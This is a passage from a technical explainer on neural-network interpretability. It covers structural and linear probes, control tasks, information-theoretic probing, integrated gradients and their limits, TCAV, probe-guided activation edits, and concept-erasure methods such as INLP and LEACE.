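By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between any two words equals the number of steps between them in the tree, so it is 4 for "store" and "was" and 3 for "store" and "chef". The same construction works for any tree. Unsquared distances cannot match even some simple trees. If a word has three dependents, each must be one unit from that word and two units from each of the other dependents. Any two dependents must then lie on directly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for all three pairs at once.

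To test the probe, Hewitt and Manning computed the distances between words in new sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and connected the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. They then counted the connections that matched the human annotation. A second probe used |Bh|², the squared length of a word's transformed vector, to predict how many steps the word is from the root of the tree. They also tested ELMo, a recurrent model slightly older than BERT.

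| Source of the tree | Correct lines | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Each word connected to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, blended with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
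| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

The fairest comparison for ELMo is with the untrained recurrent layer, which has the same design and size but random weights. ELMo beat it by 17 points, and BERT-large beat it by almost 23. Nearly half of all lines in the trees connect neighbouring words, so the simple chain in the first row gets those right without any training.

B could also reduce the vectors from 768 or 1,024 dimensions to 64 or 128 with no loss of accuracy. Syntax, at least as this probe measures it, therefore fits into a small part of the activation space, though it takes up much more than a single direction.

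Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep network trained on the same activations would almost certainly produce better trees. They chose a restricted probe so that success would support a specific geometric claim, that distances match the tree under some linear map. With a more powerful probe, the geometry could have come from the probe rather than from BERT.

### Why linear probes?

Hupkes and colleagues had preferred linear probes for a similar reason. A complex probe may work out a property that the network never uses. In 2019, tests with randomly assigned labels raised the further concern that complex probes memorise their training data. Alain and Bengio also mention a practical advantage of linear probes. Training one is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in an inferior solution.

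Belinkov describes a proposal by Pimentel and colleagues to use the most complex probe available instead, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain about a property. That reasoning is correct, but the original sentence contains at least as much information about the property as any layer does. Researchers who want to know which information a network has made easy to read therefore need to limit the probe's complexity.

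Because a linear probe computes only a weighted sum of coordinates, it can miss a property that depends on how they interact. For example, if a noun were plural whenever two coordinates had the same sign and singular whenever their signs differed, no single weighted sum could separate the two groups, but a small non-linear probe could.

Researchers still use linear probes on recent models. Wang and colleagues, for example, searched Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for emotion layer by layer, following the same plan as the ResNet-50 experiment. The probes also still depend on D_P. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' work on the robot model π0.5, the probe that responded to the instruction was one they had trained with swapped instructions.

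Researchers studying grammar now combine probes with methods that change the activations. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this work that models have reusable mechanisms for some grammatical tasks. It adds that these mechanisms are spread over many components and depend on word frequency, which fits poorly with a tidy sequence of stages.

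### From a probe's weights to a direction

Unlike a non-linear probe, a linear one also provides a direction, because it amounts to a threshold on the projection along its weights. This is true of a softmax probe with two categories as well. If "plural" has the weights w_p and the constant b_p, and "singular" has w_s and b_s, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the term for "plural" gives

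probability of plural = 1 / (1 + e^-(w · h + b)), with w = w_p - w_s and b = b_p - b_s

Of all steps of a given length, a step along w raises the probe's probability of "plural" the most. So w, scaled to length one, is an obvious candidate for a "plural" direction that researchers could add to an activation.

A probe's direction is only a candidate, because the direction that best separates two groups can differ from the direction in which they differ. Suppose a toy model gives each noun two coordinates. The first is the noun's formality, plus 1 if it is plural or minus 1 if it is singular. The second is the formality alone. A singular noun of formality 3 is then (2, 3) and its plural is (4, 3), so they differ only in the first coordinate. But that coordinate alone can't reliably identify plurals, since a plural noun of formality 0 has a first coordinate of 1, which is lower than the singular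 noun's 2. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the formality and leaves 1 for plurals and -1 for singulars, so a probe with the weights (1, -1) classifies every noun correctly.

Adding (1, -1) to the singular noun gives (3, 2), which the probe classifies as plural. But (3, 2) is the plural of a noun with formality 2, so the edit has also made the noun less formal. The true change from singular to plural is along (1, 0). Training rewards only correct labels, so the probe's weights need not point in that direction. Experiments are needed to show whether a step along a probe's weights also changes a real model's output. Giulianelli and colleagues began such experiments in 2018, using a probe's gradients to edit a language model's activations.

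## 2013–2020: attribution, from input words to internal concepts

A probe's direction comes from labelled examples, and its training doesn't use the model's output. Attribution methods start from one of the model's predictions and assign each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a share of the responsibility for it.

The simplest attribution method uses gradients. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed the gradient of a category's score with respect to every pixel of a photograph. They drew the results as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. For text, researchers take the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, because a word itself can't vary by small amounts.

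A common variant multiplies each gradient by the value of its input. In a linear model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, this gives w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which add up to the score, so each product is a natural measure of its input's contribution. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the input values, and the products need not add up to the output.

### Where the output is flat

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how gradients can fail, using a network with one input and one neuron that computes f(x) = min(x, 1). If x is the amount of praise in a review and f(x) is the network's rating of how favourable the review is, the rating rises with praise until x = 1 and then stays at 1, so the gradient is zero for any x above 1.

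At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the praise gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. The gradient correctly shows that a little more praise would change nothing, but it is a poor measure of how much the existing praise contributed.

To measure that contribution, we need a reference input, which Sundararajan and colleagues call the baseline. They use a black image for photographs and all-zero embeddings for text. In the toy example, the baseline is x' = 0. We then move from the baseline to the input in small steps, multiply each step by the gradient at that point, and add up the results.

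With several inputs, we move along the straight line from x' to x. The point a fraction α of the way along is x' + α(x - x'). When α grows by a tiny amount dα, input i moves by (x_i - x_i')dα, and this changes the output by that distance times the gradient for input i. Adding up these changes over the whole line gives the integrated gradient:

IG_i = (x_i - x_i') × ∫₀¹ (gradient of F for input i, at x' + α(x - x')) dα

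The integrated gradients of all the inputs sum to F(x) - F(x'), the total change in the output. This property is called completeness.

In the toy example, the line from 0 to 2 passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its integral over α is ½. Multiplying by x - x' = 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

Computers approximate the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give 0.8 in the toy example, and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the right total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to F(x) - F(x').

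The method exposed faults in some models. In a model that predicted what kind of answer a question called for, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no answer. In a chemistry model, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, and the researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

### Choosing a method by its axioms

Attribution methods are hard to test by experiment. Researchers can blank out the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the score falls, but it may fall only because the network wasn't trained on pictures with missing pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore listed properties that any method should have. Sensitivity requires that if only one input differs from the baseline and the output differs too, that input gets a non-zero attribution. Gradients can fail this requirement. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1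 − x) rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that always give the same outputs.

They also argued that integrated gradients are unique because, of the many paths from the baseline to the input, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves that the method is unique under other sets of axioms.

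Reasonable methods can still disagree. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight line from baseline to input. Methods based on Shapley values, such as the popular SHAP, switch the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and average each input's effect over all possible orders. Whichever input is switched second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a credit of ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

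### Maps from networks with random weights

In the 2018 workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that explanations for networks with random weights were much like those for trained networks. If so, such explanations could reveal little about what a network had learned.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, disputed this in *A Note about*, their reply to the workshop paper. They examined its results on handwritten digits. The workshop paper had measured the rank correlation between maps, which compares how they rank the pixels. But nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black, like the baseline, so x_i - x_i' is zero, which makes their attribution zero whatever the weights are. The comparison had also discarded the signs of the attributions,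 which left these pixels tied for last place in both maps and pushed the correlation close to 1.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors gave about the same correlation, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they restored the signs, the correlation dropped to 0. They added that they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy and had checked only integrated gradients on one set of images.

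In the full study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised the weights of a photograph classifier in 17 stages, from the output layer down. They redrew the maps after each stage and reported their correlations with the originals, both with and without signs. Maps of plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random.

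The signs of the integrated gradients became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird was still visible many stages later. The outline remained because the formula multiplies by x - x', which copies the image's outlines into the map. A viewer could easily mistake this for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's strokes. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without a trained model.

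These tests can rule a method out, but passing them is weak evidence in its favour. Plain gradients pass, for example, but still give the wrong credit at x = 2. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed as well.

### What an attribution cannot tell you

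A drawback of completeness is that integrated gradients can't distinguish between the three functions below. Each rises from 0 at the baseline x' = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, so each gets an integrated gradient of 1.

| Function | Behaviour near x = 2 | Gradient at x = 2 | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | Rising | 0.5 | 1 |
| min(x, 1) | Flat | 0 | 1 |
| 3x up to x = 1, then 5 - 2x | Falling | -2 | 1 |

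Someone who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether a slightly larger x would raise the output, lower it or leave it alone.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, the method treats each function separately. Suppose a user has a rule for inferring from the attribution how the output responds to one input. For any reasonably flexible class of models, the rule's guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms, so its guarantees are no better than those of random guessing.

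A worst-case theorem may not describe how attribution methods perform on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

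The theorem concerns the use of attributions to predict the effect of a change near the input. It doesn't show that integrated gradients are bad at dividing up the difference from a baseline, which is a separate task. But people do use attributions for prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

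Sarpong and Commey (2026) draw a milder conclusion from such results in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Because every method depends on choices such as the baseline and the path, they ask researchers to report those choices with the attributions. The choices matter a great deal in practice. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

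Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same method. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, equally accurate models can rely on either one. A single ranking that puts one input above the other for all these models must be wrong about some of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formally proves a conflict of this kind.

To predict how changing the input affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend plain gradients if the change is tiny. For larger changes, they suggest running the model on many altered versions of the input. With ten inputs and a smooth enough model, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive to a 5% change, with no false alarms.

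### Are attention weights explanations?

Attention weights seemed to provide attributions without extra computation. Researchers often read a large weight as a sign that the model relied on the word at that position. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that, in a recurrent network with attention, a word can also affect the output through the network's internal state, which this reading leaves out.

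In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks on tasks such as classifying reviews. They found that the weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They then searched, one text at a time, for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them.

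For example, suppose a network attends to two positions whose vectors would give positive scores of 2.0 and 1.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the combined score is 1.99, and with the weights swapped it is 1.91. Since a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each position, the vectors can easily be this similar.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights freely for each text, whereas a real model produces all its weights with one trained mechanism. They therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They also transferred the original and alternative weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately, and the original weights were more useful there. On some datasets, however, a model with equal weights for every word did about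 as well as one with learned weights, so attention could explain little in those cases.

Jain and Wallace's search shows that several sets of attention weights can be compatible with the same prediction, so a heat map of attention isn't the only possible account of that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's transfer test shows that learned weights can contain real information about which words matter, but not that the original model reached its prediction because of those words. The weak correlation between attention weights and gradients is the hardest result to interpret, since gradients can themselves credit the wrong words.

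### From pixels to concepts

Pixels and words are often the wrong units for an explanation. Someone who wants to know whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes would have to look through many saliency maps and guess. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, attribute predictions to concepts instead. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), combines a linear probe with a gradient:

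1. Collect pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, run both through the network, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length one, are the concept activation vector v, the normal to the boundary between the sets.
3. Take a photograph of a zebra with the activation a. Let h(a) be the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from a. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is S = ∇h(a) · v, where ∇h(a) is the gradient of the score at a.
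4. Repeat this for many photographs of zebras. The TCAV score is the share of them with S above 0.

If S is 3, 2, 0.5, 0.1 and -1 for five photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8, because four of the five values are positive. The score depends only on the sign of S, so 0.1 counts as much as 3. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the sizes.

Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if the "concept" pictures are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures. They then run a two-sided t-test on the TCAV scores and discard the concept if the average doesn't differ significantly from 0.5.

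With 500 runs, this test can detect very small effects. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors from 0.5. A concept can therefore be statistically significant without being important. Also, the retraining changes only the random pictures, so the test cannot detect a problem with the pictures of stripes.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two well-known networks that classify photographs. To compare stripes with other textures, they trained the method's classifier to tell striped pictures from pictures of those textures. Dots sometimes got a high score for zebras at one layer but failed the significance test. Wherever the vectors passed the test, stripes were the most important texture. The networks were also sensitive to concepts that had never been among their labels. For example, "female" was highly relevant to the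 category "apron".

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV against a known answer, using networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The share of wrong captions differed between networks. Testing each network on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

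The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. At grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant one. At grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. This fits the network's tendency to grade many grade 1 cases as grade 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1. TCAV could not do that, because it only measures a concept's influence.

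### Attacking the examples

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, found a weakness in the first step. They altered only the pictures of stripes, not the network or the photographs of zebras, and changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. They chose changes that moved these pictures' activations towards the average activation of unrelated pictures. The classifier then produced a different v, and stripes no longer seemed to matter for classifying zebras.

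Researchers altered pictures of corgis so that their activations moved closer to those of honeycomb textures, which made "corgi" look important for recognising honeycombs. The effect remained when they repeated the analysis with 70 sets of random pictures. Changes designed for one network also hid the importance of stripes in two others, including an image transformer.

These results show that the concept vector v can change a great deal when the example pictures change in ways that are hard to see. That would matter just as much to someone who wanted to add v to an activation. An attacker needs access to the concept pictures, however, so the results do not show that TCAV fails when nobody has tampered with them.

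### A prediction about steering

Kim and colleagues also write S as a limit:

S = lim [h(a + εv) - h(a)] / ε, as ε goes to 0

The expression a + εv is a steered activation, and S is the score's rate of change along v. For a finite step, a Taylor expansion gives

h(a + εv) = h(a) + εS + ½ε²vᵀHv + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of h at a. For small ε, the terms after εS are negligible, so εS is the first-order prediction of what adding εv does to the score. Subtracting εv should change it by -εS.

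Suppose a toy network's zebra score is 4p - p², where p is the projection of the activation on v. The score is highest at p = 2, a typical amount of stripes for a zebra. At p = 1, the score is 3 and S = 4 - 2p = 2.

| Step along v | Change that S predicts | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | -3 |

A positive S correctly predicts that a small step makes the network more likely to answer "zebra", but a step of 3 makes that answer less likely.

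We can remove this error with the idea behind integrated gradients, which is to recompute S at every point from a to a + εv and integrate to get the exact change. In the toy network, S falls from 2 to -2 over a step of 2 and averages 0, as in the table. But this requires running the rest of the network on many steered activations, when a single run on a + εv already gives the exact change. Gradients save time mainly when there are too many candidate changes to try one by one, and researchers later used them this way to estimate the effects of activation patching.

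## 2018–2023: does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can label parts of speech with 97% accuracy without having found any grammar in a model's activations. Most English words have the same part of speech nearly every time they appear, and it's usually easy to tell from an activation which word it belongs to. With almost a million labelled words to train on, a probe could memorize that "chef" is a noun, "ate" is a verb, and so on.

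Researchers dealt with memorisation by designing stricter tests for probes. But even if the grammar is in the activations, the model might never use it. To find out whether it does, researchers had to change the activations and see how the output changed.

### Probing for random labels

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented tasks that have nothing to do with language. They took the 45 part-of-speech tags and gave every word in the vocabulary one of them at random. "Chef" might always count as an adverb, for example, and "ate" as a plural noun. A probe can get these labels right only by working out which word it is looking at and remembering that word's tag. They call this a control task, and they define

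selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task

They tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, the recurrent model that Hewitt and Manning also studied.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

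The large non-linear probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on real grammar but by over 20 points on nonsense labels, so its small advantage on grammar may come from memorising words. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off some of its units during training. It did not help here, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did.

The results were worse on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe. In the control version of the task, each word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with a hidden layer scored 93.0% on this version, higher than on the real task, so its selectivity was negative.

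Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more.

That explanation also suggests a weakness in the measure, because accuracy on a control task can depend on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), this accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with one that had random weights. A low control score can therefore mean that the probe is bad at memorising, or that the activations make words hard to identify. Control tasks are still useful as a warning, and researchers continue to use them, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*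 (2025).

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that nobody should handicap a probe at all. They start from a definition. The information that an activation R contains about a label T is the amount by which R reduces our uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty before we see the activation, which is 3.61 bits for English parts of speech in their data. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute it directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. If q is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label, the average of -log₂ q can never fall below H(T | R). So

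I(T; R) ≥ H(T) - average of -log₂ q

Pimentel and colleagues' probe for English had an average loss of 0.23 bits on BERT's activations, so the activations contain at least 3.38 bits about part of speech. A better probe would bring this minimum closer to the true amount, so deliberately weakening the probe would only make the estimate worse. They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when learning words is part of knowing a language.

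The baseline was fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. It left 0.39 bits of uncertainty in English, and BERT, which reads the whole sentence, left only 0.16 bits less. BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in five of the eleven languages tested. On the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven, but its largest gain was 12% of the total uncertainty.

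Taken to its conclusion, the argument undermines probing. A sentence contains at least as much information about its grammar as any layer's activations do, so Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would teach us about the language and nothing about the model.

Real probes are imperfect, as Pimentel and colleagues' own results show. In Basque, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained when the probe used BERT's activations, compared with 0.29 when it used fastText's vectors. A perfect probe would do at least as well with BERT, because BERT's activations also identify the word. The real probe did worse because it had limited text to learn from and the information in BERT was harder to extract. Even the strongest available probe therefore partly measures how easy the information is to extract. They recommend that researchers define this ease rigorously, but do not attempt it themselves.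 A follow-up, *Pareto Probing* (2020), proposes judging probes on accuracy and complexity together, since either alone can mislead.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed a measure of how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to know all the labels.

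If they share a trained probe, a label to which it gives probability q costs -log₂ q bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. But Bob doesn't have the probe to begin with, and the cost of getting it to him has to count too. One solution is for both of them to train the same probe as they go along:

1. Alice sends the first small block of labels without any compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
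2. Both train a probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block.
3. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels.

If a label has two values, such as singular and plural, sending the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on them gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 each time, the next 100 take about 15 bits. If it gives only 0.6, they take 74. The description length is the total number of bits, which is small when a probe can learn the pattern from few examples. Voita and Titov also used a second code that transmits the probe's weights directly, with simpler probes taking fewer bits. The two codes gave similar results.

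The table compares part-of-speech tagging with a control task on the layers of ELMo. Layer 0 contains the word vectors before any context is added.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Thousands of bits, real | Thousands of bits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels than for real grammar, but the random labels took 1.7 times as many bits. The second code also removed units that the probe did not need. At layer 1, this left the probe's two hidden layers with 55 and 35 units for real grammar, and 272 and 260 for the random labels.

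Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed and lower accuracy with another, while their description lengths stayed well apart. The measure is still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). It is a good measure of how easily a probe can read a concept, but it doesn't test whether the model also reads it.

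### Properties that the task never needed

A simple test of whether probe accuracy implies use is to train a model on a task where a property is useless, then probe for it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help a model choose an answer.

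They trained one recurrent model on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs. A probe for tense scored 82.8% on the first model and 82.9% on the second, where guessing would score 50%. The results for singular and plural were much the same. The test verbs did not appear in the probes' training data, so the probes had not memorised which words were past tense.

Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to around 63%, but it was still the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

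In a final experiment, the "sentences" were strings of the letters a, b and c, and the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The inserted c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect its presence from the network's activations well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information.

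Ravichander and colleagues conclude that networks encode properties incidentally, so a probe cannot identify what a model relies on. They tested small recurrent networks and simpler models that add up word vectors. Their conclusion may matter less for a large language model, because predicting the next word gives it some reason to track nearly every property of a text, and so few properties are useless to it. But a property can be useful in general and still play no part in the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

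### Changing a verb by correcting a probe

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used probes to change a language model's behavior before most of this debate. It studied subject-verb agreement. In "The estimate by the two economists suggests", the verb has to agree with "estimate", although the plural "economists" comes right before the verb. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. The test had 41 real sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and 369 nonsense versions made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical form. The model passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

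They first trained probes to predict from the activations whether the main verb would be singular or plural. In the second layer, the probes were right about 90% of the time on sentences that the model got right, and about 62% of the time on sentences that it got wrong. Probes for separate word positions showed that the trouble often started at the subject, before the model had read any misleading noun. So that is where Giulianelli and colleagues intervened:

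1. They ran the model up to the subject and paused it.
2. They applied four probes, one for each of the two vectors that an LSTM keeps in each layer.
3. They compared each prediction with the correct answer, and computed the gradient of the error with respect to the activation.
4. They moved the activation against the gradient, with a step size of 0.5, and let the model read the rest of the sentence.

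For a linear probe trained in the usual way, step 4 has a simple form. Let w be the probe's weights, p the probability it gives to "plural", and y the correct answer, which is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The gradient is (p - y)w, so the new activation is

h_new = h + 0.5(y - p)w

If the subject is plural, the step adds 0.35w when the probe gives this a probability of 0.3, but only 0.01w when the probability is 0.98. This is effectively steering, with a larger step when the probe's error is larger.

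Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the real sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. For example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had slightly preferred "suggest" (with a score of -5.70) to the correct "suggests" (-5.75). After the intervention, it preferred "suggests" (-5.69) to "suggest" (-6.44). The change lasted until the verb, several words later, and grew along the way in parts of the network. The predictions for other words hardly changed.

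The percentages make the effect sound bigger than it was, since the gain on the real sentences was three sentences out of 41. The 18 extra successes among the nonsense sentences are better evidence. The procedure also needs to know the correct answer in advance, so it doesn't produce a better language model. Giulianelli and colleagues did not report what happens after a step of the same size in a random direction, or towards the wrong answer. Still, a step in a direction that the model ignored probably wouldn't have fixed its verbs. Researchers later used similar gradient steps to guide the text that transformers write.

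### Erasing a concept

The opposite experiment is to delete a concept and see what the model can no longer do. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced the best-known early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), to stop classifiers from using protected attributes such as gender.

Suppose a linear probe with weights w detects the concept. Projecting out w gives

h_new = h - (w · h / |w|²) w

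The probe now gives every input the same score. But a new probe trained on the projected activations often still beats chance, because several directions can each carry part of the concept. INLP projects out the new probe's weights too, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. The complete edit multiplies each activation by P_m … P₁P₀, where P₀ is the first projection matrix and P_m is the last. Each round removes one dimension for a concept with two values, and may remove more for a concept with many.

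Repeated projection damages the activations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection shortens them, and that enough projections would reduce them all to zero. An alternative, "mean projection", removes the difference of means in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared it with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. Mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the nearest neighbours of unrelated words less, but INLP did better on one standard test of bias.

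One projection is enough because it gives every category the same average activation, so a linear probe has the same average score for all of them. A probe's usual training loss is a convex function of its score, so its average loss over a category is at least the loss at that category's average score. The linear probe therefore can't achieve a lower loss than a probe that ignores the activations and gives every input that average score.

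LEACE, a method from 2023, also equalises the means, but with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference of means, μ the average of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Then

h_new = h - δ × [u · (h - μ)] / (u · δ), with u = Σ⁻¹δ

LEACE measures the concept along u, which accounts for everything else that varies, and removes it along δ. It computes this edit with a formula, so it needs no repeated training.

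The toy nouns from the discussion of probe weights show the difference. Each noun's first coordinate was its formality plus 1 if plural or minus 1 if singular, and its second was its formality. The best probe had weights (1, -1), while the difference of means lay along (1, 0). Suppose singular and plural nouns are equally common and equally formal on average. A noun of formality 3 then changes as follows:

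| Method | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (2, 3) | (4, 3) |
| INLP, one round | (2.5, 2.5) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| LEACE | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

After one round of INLP, plurals still have slightly higher coordinates on average, so INLP runs a second round, which also erases formality. Mean projection erases grammatical number in one step but also removes the formality information in the first coordinate. LEACE removes only grammatical number.

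If plural nouns tended to be more formal, LEACE could not erase number and leave formality perfectly readable, because a probe could then use formality to predict number better than chance. Any method that removes every linear trace of one concept must therefore damage the concepts that correlate with it. Kumar and colleagues raised a related objection to probe-based removal in 2022. A probe uses whatever helps it predict the labels, including correlated concepts, so deleting what it found can delete those concepts as well.

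All of these methods guarantee only that linear probes fail. A non-linear probe could still read a concept that depends on how coordinates interact.

### What BERT loses

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They found no relationship between this drop and how accurately a probe could read the erased property, so probe accuracy did not indicate how much BERT used a property.

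Deleting anything from an activation may hurt the model's performance, so the damage should be compared with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiment with newer methods, and INLP did poorly in this comparison. One set of results covers BERT's predictions of masked words, where the unaltered model scored 57.0.

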